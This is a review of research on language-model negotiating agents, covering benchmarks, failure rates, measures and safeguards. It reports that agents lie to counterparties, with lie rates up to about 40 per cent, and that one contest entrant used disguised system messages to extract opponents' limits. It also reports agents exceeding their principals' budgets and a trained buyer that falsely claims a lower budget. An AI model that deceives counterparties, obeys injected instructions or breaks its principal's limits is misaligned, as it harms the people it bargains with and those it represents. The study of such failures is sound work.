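gain = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise. Suppose an order costs $20 on average and is worth $40 to the customer. A restaurant that charges $18 and has outdoor seating gives a gain of $22. One that charges $15 but has no outdoor seating leaves the customer $15 worse off, because the meal is worth nothing to them without it. Customer agents therefore had to ask questions before they bought, as the search results gave only names and descriptions.

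When the software gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the largest total gain customers could have made. When agents had to search for themselves, the commercial models still did better than a shopper who bought from the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored the extras, so talking to the businesses evidently helped.

But the agents rarely compared proposals. Every model tested strongly favoured the first one it received, choosing it between 60 and 100 per cent of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100 per cent in some tests. The most varied choices were GPT-4.1's in the contractor market, where it took the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent. The order of the search results mattered much less. Given a list of three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked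 each about equally often.

Taking the first proposal can be sensible if the others are no better or waiting has serious drawbacks. But an agent that could easily hold several proposals open gives up the main benefit of parallel negotiation by taking the first. If offers are random, like those of Maya's buyers, the first averages 0.5 and the best of three averages 0.75. A business whose customers take the first proposal also has more reason to answer quickly than to cut its price.

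Agents could recognise the low offers discussed so far as low. In an open market, an agent may accept a poor deal because it never waits to see a better one. GPT-5.1 failed to find the richest buyer in Liu and colleagues' market for a different reason, since it usually contacted all three buyers before choosing.

### More options, worse purchases

When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total gain in the restaurant market fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. The longer list should not have hurt customers, because an agent can ignore the extra businesses. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates what that model could do.

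Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote to all of them, but its results did not improve either. Both approaches can end in a poor match, because an agent that picks a few businesses from a long list may choose badly, while one that writes to all 100 may get its first proposal from a poor match and accept it.

The researchers favour this explanation, along with the difficulty of keeping track of many conversations at once, but they present it as a hypothesis and say the effect may depend on their market design. The explanation fits the results for the three best matches, where an agent that took the first proposal was unlikely to choose badly. Xu and Zhu's planner also stopped adding conversations at some point, but only because each one cost money, whereas in Bansal and colleagues' market the extra options made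 the agents' decisions worse.

The models also differed in how easily a business could manipulate them through its description. Some resisted nearly every attempt, while others sent most of their payments to the dishonest business. Because the market was simulated and did not change over time, no agent could learn from a bad purchase and no business could lose customers over its reputation.

### One buyer, one seller and a fixed budget

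Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, studied errors that can occur even when an agent has no choice of counterparty. Each of their simulated negotiations had one buyer and one seller. The goods were based on real electronics, vehicles and properties, with real retail prices and wholesale costs that GPT-4o had estimated. Nine models played both roles, and the buyer had one of five budgets. For a car that lists at $30,000 and costs the dealer $25,000, the budgets would be:

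| Budget | Amount | Prices within both sides' limits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% above retail | $36,000 | $25,000 to $36,000 |
| Retail | $30,000 | $25,000 to $30,000 |
| Halfway between cost and retail | $27,500 | $25,000 to $27,500 |
| Wholesale cost | $25,000 | $25,000 only |
| 20% below cost | $20,000 | none |

In the last row, the agents can make a deal only if at least one of them breaks its instructions, so both should walk away, but some did not. Over all five budgets, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, exceeded its limit as a buyer 11.8 per cent of the time and sold below cost 7.9 per cent of the time. The corresponding rates were 6.3 and 5.8 per cent for GPT-3.5, and 1.7 and 0.5 per cent for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. When the buyer's budget was below cost, Qwen2.5-7B sold at a loss almost 18.5 per cent of the time.

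GPT-4o read each conversation to decide whether the two sides had a deal and at what price. If it misread a message, an innocent reply could count as a breach, so breach rates of one or two per cent are hard to interpret, but the much higher rates for the weaker models are more convincing.

When they had large budgets, several models sometimes paid more than the retail price, although they had instructions to get the lowest price possible. In the conversations the researchers examined, this often happened after the buyer revealed its budget at the seller's request. The seller then moved its price towards that figure, and the buyer agreed. DeepSeek's models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini did not overpay in this way.

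Buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the highest and lowest averages. Part of that gap is built into the test, because a buyer who can't afford the retail price can only agree to a discount. But some buyers also accepted an offer as soon as it fell within a generous budget, treating the most they were allowed to spend as a target. In other negotiations, weak buyers with small budgets kept asking for a lower price until the 30-round limit, long after the seller had named its minimum.

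None of these buyers had an outside option. A second seller offering the car at its retail price would give an agent an obvious reason to refuse a price of $33,000, but only if the agent asked for the second quote and waited for it.

Zhu and colleagues also measured what a weaker agent costs its principal, using the 39 negotiations that every pairing they compared had completed. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the average price was $1.42 million, mostly because of the properties. Replacing the seller with GPT-3.5 lowered that average by 14.1 per cent, about $201,000, while replacing only the buyer raised it by 2.1 per cent, about $30,000. As the buyer, GPT-3.5 still obtained an average discount of 3.0 per cent from the retail price, compared with 6.1 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, so a person it represented would have seen a saving and had little reason to suspect that a stronger agent could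 have saved them more.

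## How can bargaining with several parties be measured?

An experimenter can compare two agents by giving them the same negotiation, but must first decide what to measure, because agents that earn the same amount can bargain very differently.

### Two agents that earn the same

Suppose agents X and Y each have four bicycles to sell, one after another, and each bicycle is worth $100 to the principal. For each bicycle, three new buyers arrive with Ana, Ben and Carla's budgets of $120, $160 and $210. X sells all four bicycles to the middle buyer for $130 each. Y sells three, always to the richest buyer, for $180, $180 and $60, and fails to sell the fourth.

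| Measure | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's total gain | $120 | $120 |
| Deal rate | 100% | 75% |
| Total surplus, out of a possible $440 | $240 (55%) | $330 (75%) |
| Principal's share of that surplus | 50% | 36% |
| Deals with the richest buyer | 0% | 100% |
| Deals below the principal's limit | 0 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Smaller gain as a share of each deal's surplus | 50% every time | 27%, 27% and a loss |

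X has the better deal rate, but Y's rate includes the sale at $60. Without that sale, Y's deal rate would fall to 50 per cent and its principal would be $40 better off. When no price suits both sides, the right deal rate is zero. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) therefore tested candidate models for *PieArena*, a set of one-to-one negotiations adapted from business-school cases, by giving them a negotiation with no acceptable deal. They screened out the models that didn't reliably walk away.

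The principal's share of the surplus measures how well an agent bargains with the buyer it has chosen, but not how well it chose that buyer. Agent X keeps half of a $60 surplus, or $30 per deal, while agent Y averages 36 per cent of a $110 surplus, or about $40 per deal. The average also does not show that Y took 73 per cent of the surplus in two deals and lost money in the other.

Total surplus matters more to someone designing a market than to a principal. Y came closer to the upper bound because it sold to the people who valued the bicycles most, but $150 of the surplus went to the buyer who paid $60. Negotiators can also reach similar totals by behaving differently, as Qian and colleagues found with people and GPT-4o in the chip game.

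The share of deals made with the richest buyer measures how well an agent chooses its counterparty, regardless of price. The baseline in the multi-buyer market is one in three, the share expected by chance. This measure can reveal a weakness that a count of contacts would miss. GPT-5.1 wrote to nearly every buyer in that market but usually sold to one who wasn't the richest.

A count of breaches leaves out their size, and an agent that sells every bicycle for only $101 commits none. Measuring how equally the two sides split the gains can also mislead. Y's two good deals were less equal than X's deals, but the buyer still gained $30, and the principal gained $80 instead of $30.

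None of these measures covers honesty, so ranking models by outcome alone would miss differences in how often they lie. In PieArena, Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40 per cent and GPT-5.2 about 34 per cent, while the rates for xAI's models were in the single or low double digits.

A real contest produced a tie much like the one between X and Y. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, report on the league in which a central agent makes a series of deals whose values depend on one another, as in Claire's dinner plans. Entrants played both the central agent and its opponents.

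| Joint winner | Score as central agent | Score as opponent | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUFL | 0.714 | 0.084 | 0.399 |
| SAC Agent | 0.733 | 0.064 | 0.399 |

RUFL searches a tree of possible later deals before it commits to a deal, while SAC Agent acts as if no more deals will follow. A principal who only needs a central agent would have a slight reason to prefer SAC Agent, but the final score does not show this.

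### The same offer with and without another buyer

Outcomes also don't show why an agent refused an offer. An experimenter can separate the search for a better deal from an objection to unfairness by making the same low offer in two versions of a negotiation. Suppose Carla again makes a final offer of $115, and Maya's agent knows that Carla can pay $210. In one version, Ben's firm offer of $150 still stands, while in the other there is no other buyer and none will come.

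The agent has to know that a refusal is final, as in the ultimatum game that Wang and colleagues used. Otherwise, it may refuse in order to wait or haggle. If it knows this and still refuses when there is no other buyer, it can't be refusing because of a better deal elsewhere.

| With Ben's offer | With no other buyer | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Accepts | The agent refuses in order to get the better price |
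| Refuses | Refuses | Something besides a better price is enough to make it refuse |
| Accepts | Accepts | It takes any profit and fails to use its outside option |
| Accepts | Refuses | It has misunderstood the situation or answers inconsistently |

If an agent accepts an offer only when Ben is present, profit-seeking does not explain its choice, unless it mistook Ben for a rival seller.

Two refusals are the easiest result to misread. An agent with a fixed minimum of $120 would refuse $115 in both versions, however much Carla gained, but its refusals would look like a sense of fairness. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models with people and found that the models aimed for fixed points regardless of their bargaining power.

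A third version can separate these explanations. The experimenter keeps the offer at $115 and still leaves out the other buyers, but tells the agent that Carla can pay only $130. Maya and Carla would then each gain $15. If the agent accepts, it was probably objecting to the uneven split. If it still refuses, a fixed minimum or a mistake is more likely.

Language models don't always give the same answer, so each version needs many separate conversations. Suppose the agent refuses 90 per cent of the time with Ben's offer, 30 per cent without it, and 10 per cent without it when Carla's budget is also lower. Ben's offer then raised refusals by 60 percentage points and the uneven split raised them by 20, leaving 10 that neither explains.

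Ben's offer might account for part of the 60 points by raising the price the agent considers fair. An experimenter could check this by giving Maya two bicycles, so that she can sell to both buyers.

### AgenticPay

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a broad set of tests called AgenticPay. Its first version has 111 tasks in eight arrangements, from one buyer and one seller with one product to several of each. Eighty of the tasks come from ten business scenarios, such as selling used cars or buying software for a company, and the rest test basic skills. In the main test, the same model plays every buyer and seller.

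The overall score, out of 100, gives 30 points for reaching a deal, up to 55 for the deal's quality and up to 15 for speed. Quality is highest when the price is halfway between the two sides' limits, so the score partly measures how evenly they split the gains. When Claude Opus 4.5 played both an aggressive seller and a buyer in a hurry, it scored only 44.1 because the buyer conceded early. The same seller with a budget-conscious buyer scored 92.7, although the seller's principal might well have preferred the hurried buyer.

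Across all the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86.9, Gemini 3 Flash 82.2 and GPT-5.2 81.7, and all three always reached a deal. Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.5 and ran out of time in nearly half of its negotiations. In 46 per cent of those failures, the two sides had come within five currency units of each other.

Liu, Gu and colleagues also compared negotiating with one party after another with negotiating in parallel.

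| Model | Score, one after another | Score, in parallel | Deal rate, one after another | Deal rate, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.2 | 80.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.2 | 78.7 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8 | 70.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5 | 58.9 | 67% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.8 | 29.3 | 42% | 58% |

The researchers conclude that the choice hardly matters for the strongest models and that parallel bargaining helps the weaker ones. But Gemini 3 Flash lost 5.5 points, more than either open model gained. Every deal rate in the comparison is a multiple of one twelfth, which suggests that each model played only 12 tasks with each method. If so, Qwen3-14B made one more deal when bargaining in parallel, and Llama made two more.

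The three strongest models' lower scores may reflect prices that moved further from the midpoint rather than worse bargaining. When these models bargained in parallel, their seller scores rose and their buyer scores fell.

In this first version, scores rose as the number of buyers and sellers grew, by about 5 points for GPT-5.2 and more than 14 for Qwen3-14B. The researchers suggest that a larger market makes it easier to find a compatible partner. A later version of the paper has 160 tasks with product images and more terms to settle, such as the length of a lease or the return policy. In that version, the average score instead fell by 5.7 points from one-to-one bargaining to larger markets, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored only 42.3 overall.

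The tasks, models and scoring all changed between the versions, so we can't tell what reversed the result. Perhaps extra parties help when the agent is mainly negotiating price, but make the task harder when it also has to work out which terms each party cares about.

The later version also shows how the choice of measure affects a ranking. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher overall than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (35.6 against 34.8), partly because it ran out of time less often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better on the two sides' combined gain and on the Nash product, which multiplies one side's gain by the other's. Gains of 0.5 and 0.5 have a product of 0.25, while gains of 0.8 and 0.2 have the same sum but a product of 0.16.

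*MultiAgentBench* (2025) includes a smaller market with two buyers and two sellers. It gives each agent its own personality and priorities, so the results reflect these assigned traits as well as the models.

### Contracts that depend on each other

The Supply Chain Management League, part of the same yearly competition as the league that RUFL and SAC Agent won, tests agents whose contracts affect each other. Each agent runs a factory and bargains with several suppliers or customers at once over price and quantity. The contracts at the two ends of the supply chain are fixed. A factory that does not deliver what it promised pays a penalty.

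Suppose a factory needs ten units and has three suppliers. If it asks each for ten, it may end up with thirty, but if it asks each for three or four, one refusal leaves it short. The best quantity to request from one supplier therefore depends on what the others are likely to accept.

The league has two tracks. In OneShot, goods perish at the end of each simulated day, and an agent either buys or sells. In Standard, an agent does both, pays to store leftover goods and also negotiates delivery dates, so a bad contract can hurt it for several simulated days.

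The organisers rank agents by accumulated profit, which reflects overbuying, shortages and poor prices together but doesn't show which of them hurt an agent. In 2025 the top four OneShot scores lay between 1.0892 and 1.0915. One of these agents concentrated on avoiding losses, while another, AlmostEqualAgent, shared the surplus nearly equally to settle quickly. The profit ranking can't show whether equal sharing is a fair way to trade or only helps agents reach agreement quickly.

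Aydoğan and colleagues report that, for the second year running, the winners of both tracks relied more on rules written for this game than on models of their opponents. Such rules may be robust in a volatile market. Teams could also tune them to the game, because it hadn't changed since 2024 and earlier entrants' code was public. The 2024 OneShot winner took part again and still had the top score. Keeping old winners in the contest gives the organisers a fixed benchmark for new agents.

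### Comparing agents with a theoretical ideal

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compares nine models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other side's offers. This comparison shows how far all the models fall short of the equilibrium, which ranking them against each other doesn't. The negotiations are one-to-one, and both sides get nothing if they don't reach a deal, so the study doesn't test how agents search among counterparties.

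A buyer and a seller must agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand for the product is high or low. When each model played both sides, the agents reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium.

Whether that delay matters depends on how much each extra round shrinks the gains. At 10 per cent a round, a deal in round three is worth 81 per cent of the same deal in round one. In the experiment, each extra round shrank a party's gains by between 10 and 60 per cent. After this discount the agents kept 66.2 per cent of the surplus, against 96.4 per cent in the equilibrium. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max captured 98.7 per cent before the discount and 50.8 per cent after it, the lowest discounted share of the nine. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures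 as a stress test, since a round between two language models takes seconds in practice.

The weakest model from each company accepted loss-making deals in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest never did. The researchers excluded these deals from their analysis of what affects the buyer's share, because a share means little when one side loses money. That analysis therefore omits the worst mistakes.

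The equilibrium can also be used to test whether agents split more evenly than theory predicts. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, the predicted buyer's share was about 13 per cent, but buyers played by the models got 40 per cent. When the buyer was much more patient, the prediction was 91 per cent and they got 71 per cent. These more even splits could reflect a norm of fairness, but they could also arise because the agents failed to exploit the other side's impatience.

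### Testing against a population of opponents

In a contest led by researchers at MIT, people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, and each agent then bargained one-to-one with every other (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). The researchers measured the value an agent claimed, the value the two sides created, the impression the agent left on the other side and the number of turns it took. The final study, published in the journal PNAS in 2026, covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

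Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but earned less from each one. Suppose a warm agent closes 90 per cent of its negotiations and gains $40 per deal, while a cold one closes 60 per cent and gains $50 per deal. The warm agent averages $36 per negotiation and the cold one $30, but comparing only completed deals would put the cold agent ahead. The entrants chose their own instructions, so warm agents may also have differed from cold ones in other ways.

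One entrant told its agent to win by ruthless tactics, and other agents often walked away from it. Each negotiation was separate, so they weren't leaving for another opponent. Walking away in this setting resembles refusing an offer when there is no other buyer, although the ruthless agent may have demanded terms beyond their limits.

### Rankings that change with the opponents

Before the final round, Vaccaro and colleagues calculated that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent would usually be enough for the same agent to win 95 per cent of simulated contests. This shows only that the ranking is stable when the entrants stay the same.

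Suppose a tough agent gains $60 from soft opponents and $10 from tough ones, while a flexible agent gains $45 and $30. If a share *p* of the opponents is soft, the tough agent averages 10 + 50*p* and the flexible agent 30 + 15*p*. The tough agent has the higher average only when more than 57 per cent of the opponents are soft, so the agents' ranking depends on the mix of opponents entered.

Testing a model only against itself can hide its weaknesses, as happened with GPT-4o's generous offers in the chip game. In Liang and Xu's study, a Qwen3-Max buyer took 91 per cent of the surplus from a Qwen3-Max seller, which could mean that the model is a strong buyer or a weak seller. When the researchers paired it with other companies' best models, Qwen3-Max kept 27 per cent as a seller, the lowest share of the three models tested. Gemini 3 Pro split the surplus almost evenly with itself but took 67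 per cent when buying from the other models.

A strong partner can also raise a weak model's score. In AgenticPay's one-to-one tasks that paired different models, Llama-3.1-8B reached a deal 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 51 per cent when it played every role across the whole benchmark. The tasks differed, which may explain part of the gap.

When all the agents in a negotiation contest run on the same model, a high rank can come from exploiting a weakness that other models lack. All the agents in the MIT-led contest that Vaccaro and colleagues describe ran on GPT-4o-mini. One successful entrant sent messages disguised as system instructions, which tricked opponents into revealing their best offers. A method that works on one copy of a model may well work on all of them.

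### Games that models may have read about

A model's training data may also include the game. PieArena's cases come from standard course material, though Zhu, Cui and colleagues argue that live opponents make a test harder to exploit than a fixed list of questions. A model can't memorise replies that depend on what the other side says, but if it was trained on the teaching notes for a case, it may start with information about what the other side wants. To remove that advantage, the experimenter would have to change the parties' priorities as well as the numbers.

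Entrants can also tune an agent to a familiar game. Vaccaro and colleagues let people practise on the sale of a lamp and a negotiation between a landlord and a tenant, then added the sale of a chair and a job offer in the final round. The added games test whether an entrant's instructions work beyond the practice games, but not whether GPT-4o-mini's training data included similar negotiations.

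## What makes a negotiating agent hard to exploit, and fair to the other side?

An agent can lose its principal's money by breaking a price limit, promising the same goods twice or conceding too easily. Each failure needs its own safeguard, and most of these safeguards don't help the counterparty.

### Limits that the model cannot change

The simplest safeguard is ordinary software that checks each price after the language model proposes it and before the counterparty sees it. If Maya's minimum is $100 and the model offers to sell for $90, the software blocks the message and has the model write another. This works whether the $90 came from bad arithmetic, a persuasive buyer or an instruction hidden in the buyer's message.

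Telling a model its limit is less reliable. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a budget and told them to quit if they couldn't buy within it. Llama-3.3-70B went over budget in 15.6 per cent of negotiations and Qwen3-30B in 10.4 per cent. Qwen3-30B's rate rose to 32.4 per cent when GPT-5.4 was the seller. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning never went over budget in about 500 negotiations as a buyer, though its true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent.

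The sellers in this study did have an enforced limit. Software intercepted any seller's message that offered a price below cost, so no seller could close a deal at a loss.

The software needs a fixed field to read the price from. If the model writes "fine, $90 it is" in its text but enters $110 in that field, the message still passes the software's check, and the buyer has reason to feel cheated. The software also can't check whether the limit is right or whether a deal within it is good.

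The check also doesn't stop tricks like the disguised system messages in the MIT-led contest from revealing the limit. The software could give the model only the next price to ask for, since the model can't reveal a limit it doesn't know. A buyer could still learn the limit by pushing until the price stopped falling.

### When two buyers accept at once

Checking each conversation separately won't stop an agent from selling the same bicycle twice. Suppose Maya's agent asks Ben for $155 and Carla for $180, and both accept within a second of each other. Both prices are above the $100 minimum, so the software approves both sales.

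To prevent this, the designer can allow only one component to make binding commitments for all the conversations. The sale would then go like this:

1. The agent tells Ben and Carla in advance that a sale is final only when Maya's side confirms it, which will take up to a minute after they accept.
2. Ben's acceptance arrives, then Carla's. The component holds both until the minute is over.
3. It chooses Carla's $180, records the bicycle as sold, and only then sends her the confirmation.
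4. It tells Ben that the bicycle has gone and ends the other conversations.

In step 3, the component records the sale before confirming it because if it confirmed first and then crashed, it might restart with the bicycle still listed and confirm Ben's purchase too. The minute's wait earns Maya $25, because without it the component would have confirmed the first acceptance, which was Ben's. A longer wait might bring in more acceptances, but it would give both buyers time to find another bicycle.

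On marketplaces where an acceptance immediately binds both sides, the component should allow only one firm offer per bicycle at a time. The agent can still invite everyone to bid and then accept one bid. A buying agent needs the same control over money. Otherwise, with $300 to spend, it could make two firm offers of $200 that each pass the price check, and owe $400 if both are accepted.

The case for this component is based more on logic than on experiments, and the component has gaps. If the agent writes "it's yours" to Ben, he may stop looking for a bicycle, whatever is in the formal message. The component also can't help when all the counterparties refuse together, as the linked sellers in Xu and Zhu's market often did.

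### Training on results

An agent can stay within its limits and still bargain badly. Liu and colleagues tried to correct both faults by training Qwen3-30B as a buyer, facing one seller at a time. For a completed deal, the buyer's reward was

(budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

In one example, the buyer had $56 for a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. Paying $30 would give the buyer a reward of (56 − 30)/(56 − 23.24), or about 0.79. Paying the full $56 or leaving without a deal would give 0, and offering more than the budget would end the negotiation with a reward of −1. When the budget was below the seller's cost, every possible deal had a negative reward, so the buyer did best to walk away.

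The untrained buyer opened at $50 for the cologne and raised its offer to $56 in its next message. During training, the buyer first learned to open very low, and for a while many sellers refused to deal. It then learned to open a little higher, and later to open low again without losing the sale. The trained buyer opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, and bought the cologne at that price.

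The table compares four buyers on 128 products that were not in the training set.

| Buyer | Reward | Deal rate | Share of surplus per deal | Over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.766 | 92.0% | 83.9% | 0.10% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 43.8% | 0.00% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.342 | 91.2% | 37.0% | 0.20% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.013 | 73.4% | 23.9% | 10.35% |

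Training nearly eliminated the budget breaches, but a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean about 100 breaches in 100,000 negotiations, so training doesn't replace the software check.

The trained buyer had practised only against Qwen3-30B. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer never went over budget and earned a reward of 0.408, compared with 0.182 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer. These rewards don't quite match the study's other figures. The trained buyer closed 75 per cent of negotiations and reportedly captured 40.8 per cent of the surplus in each deal, which would give a reward of about 0.31. The same calculation gives GPT-5.4 about 0.17, so the trained buyer leads either way.

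Liu and colleagues also instructed sellers to beg, insult the buyer or refuse to budge. These are the rewards:

| Buyer | Neutral seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.766 | 0.695 | 0.499 | 0.117 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 0.380 | 0.126 | −0.001 |

The trained buyer did best against all of these sellers. Begging lowered GPT-5.4's result by only 0.022, compared with 0.071 for the trained buyer, although the researchers think general models give in to begging out of a kind of artificial empathy. Stubbornness lowered both buyers' results far more. None of the sellers tried to hide instructions in a message, so the results don't show whether the trained buyer would resist that.

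### Knowing what the other side wants

A good estimate of the counterparty's priorities might also protect an agent, since it should help the agent see what to ask for in return for a concession. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* with simulated car sales. A buyer and a seller, both played by Qwen3-235B, had to agree on ten terms, including price, model, interior and warranty. They gave the buyer, the seller, both or neither a ranked list of the other side's priorities, and ran 100 negotiations for each case. They scored each agent's result from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best.

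| Who had the list | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Combined | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069. The seller's result fell by 0.044, although that drop could be chance.

The agents had understood the lists, and by the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers identified the seller's priorities in their written reasoning with accuracy above 0.7. But sellers tended to use what they knew to please the buyer. When an agent moved towards what it thought the other side wanted, it usually gained nothing on its own priorities in exchange. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got prices that differed on average by only less than $1,000 from those of sellers who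 didn't.

Suppose a luxury interior costs a dealer $500 and is worth $3,000 to the buyer. If a dealer who knows this includes it for free to please the buyer, the dealer loses $500 and the buyer gains $3,000. If the dealer charges an extra $2,000 for it, the dealer gains $1,500 and the buyer gains $1,000. The combined gain is $2,500 either way, and the dealer's estimate of what the interior is worth to the buyer is equally accurate, but the dealer benefits only by asking for something in return.

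The final price also followed the first price either side proposed much more closely than it followed how much the two sides cared about price. A counterparty can easily exploit an agent that bargains this way by naming an extreme price first.

Cosentino and colleagues then gave both agents a template that made them state what they would give and what they wanted in return before every offer. This didn't bring the deals closer to the best available. With both sides informed, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 20 per cent. The researchers call this a substantial fall in deals, but in two sets of 100 negotiations with neither the lists nor the template, 13 and 5 per cent failed, so the seven-point rise may be due to chance.

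The agents also had almost no reason to refuse anything, because any contract better than their worst possible one counted as acceptable. An agent with a real outside option might have held out for more. Another remedy would be for the language model to estimate the other side's priorities and a program to calculate the offer, as with the Bayesian agents in Qian and colleagues' chip game.

### Rules that reward honest bids

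A market's rules can also protect an agent by removing the reward for clever tactics. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value an item at 40, 65 and 90, and bid exactly those amounts. The third wins, pays 65 and gains 25.

Economists have proved that no bidder in this auction can do better than to bid its true value. A bidder's own bid determines whether it wins, but not the price it pays. Suppose the third bidder values the item at 90. If it bids 75 and a rival bids 80, it loses an item it could have bought for 80. If it bids 100 and a rival bids 95, it wins but pays 5 more than the item is worth to it.

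*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tests whether language models bid this way. It also proposes adding rules of this kind to Agent2Agent, a Google protocol that specifies how agents exchange messages but not what makes a negotiation efficient or honest. The paper's guarantees come from the older theory, and its experiments test only how models behave under the rules.

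The researchers ran 30 auctions with each of two fairly small Llama models. The item always went to the bidder who valued it most. With Llama 4 Scout, that bidder bid exactly its true value of 90 every time. With Llama 3.1 8B, it did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. The researchers report this as 100 per cent truthful against 3.3 per cent, but a bid of 89 counts as untruthful by that measure, and Llama 3.1 8B's bids averaged only about 1 below the true value. Its errors did no harm here because even a bid of 75 beat the rival's 65. Against a rival who valued the item at 80, some of those bids would have lost.

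In a second task, two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent valued A at 2 a unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. If each takes all the good it prefers, their combined value is 400, while splitting both goods equally gives 300, or 75 per cent of the maximum. Some pairs chatted freely, others had to use a fixed message format, and a third group also had software that checked each message against the rules before delivery.

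| Average share of the maximum | Free chat | Fixed format | Format and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

These averages count a failed negotiation as zero, but at least two of the three failures recorded for Llama 3.1 8B in free chat were agreements that the scoring program had missed. The checks added little to the averages. They made Llama 3.1 8B's results more consistent, but the change for Scout was too small to distinguish from chance. Albayaydh and Zhao also tried a task in which three agents had to divide five jobs among themselves. Only one of 24 attempts succeeded, partly because the researchers had not set up the free-chat version properly.

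Software of this kind can check only what a rule specifies, so it can't recognise a misleading story told in valid messages. A clumsy rule can also interfere with normal negotiation. For example, one proposed rule requires an agent to give a reason if it makes its own position worse two turns in a row, although ordinary haggling consists largely of such concessions.

### Why no rule can secure every worthwhile deal

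The auction works because only the bidders have private information. In ordinary bargaining, the buyer's value and the seller's cost are both private. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rule can then secure every worthwhile deal if the parties are free to walk away and nobody outside the deal adds money. Their proof applies when it is uncertain whether a worthwhile deal exists.

Suppose Maya has one possible buyer. Her cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from $100 to $200, and each side knows only its own figure. A fixed price of $150 gives neither side a reason to lie, but it prevents a sale when Maya's cost is $100 and the buyer's value is $120. If the price is instead halfway between the figures they report, Maya gains by overstating her cost and the buyer gains by understating the value, so some worthwhile sales fail.

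A rule that always found the deal would have to leave each side at least as well off being honest as lying. A buyer who values the bicycle at $151 can pretend to value it at $150, so the rule has to leave that buyer better off than one who really values it at $150, by $1 times the chance of a deal. Adding up these differences from the lowest value to the highest shows that the buyer must on average receive the whole surplus. The same argument applies to Maya, so together they would need twice the surplus that their deals create, and someone else would have to pay the difference.

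In this example, the average surplus would be $16.67 if every worthwhile sale took place. Without outside money, the best possible rule achieves an average of $14.06 by allowing a sale only when the buyer's value is at least $25 above Maya's cost. That rule prevents 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales, but these are the ones that would have created the least surplus.

More capable agents can't remove this loss. Even if both agents were completely honest with each other, the principals could still gain by giving their agents false limits. A failed negotiation therefore doesn't prove that either agent bargained badly.

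### What the other side has to bear

Most of these safeguards protect the principal, and some make things worse for the counterparty. Liu and colleagues' trained buyer took 84 per cent of the surplus from an ordinary seller. It told the cologne seller that it could pay no more than $30, although it had $56 to spend, and its reward included no penalty for the false claim. The formula also treats a seller who pretends to be desperate the same as one who really needs the money.

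The software in that study stopped sellers from accepting less than cost, but a real seller may have no such protection. People with a weaker agent may not notice what they lose, as the office market at Anthropic showed.

Parallel negotiation also takes up sellers' time and makes them reserve goods for orders that are later cancelled. In Xu and Zhu's reference market, the platform's best plan is to contact 13 of the 20 sellers for each order. Over 100 such orders, each seller would on average answer 65 requests and accept ten or eleven of them. It would win four or five orders, and the platform would cancel six of its acceptances. The platform's calculation includes its own cost of cancelling, but not the seller's time or reserved goods.

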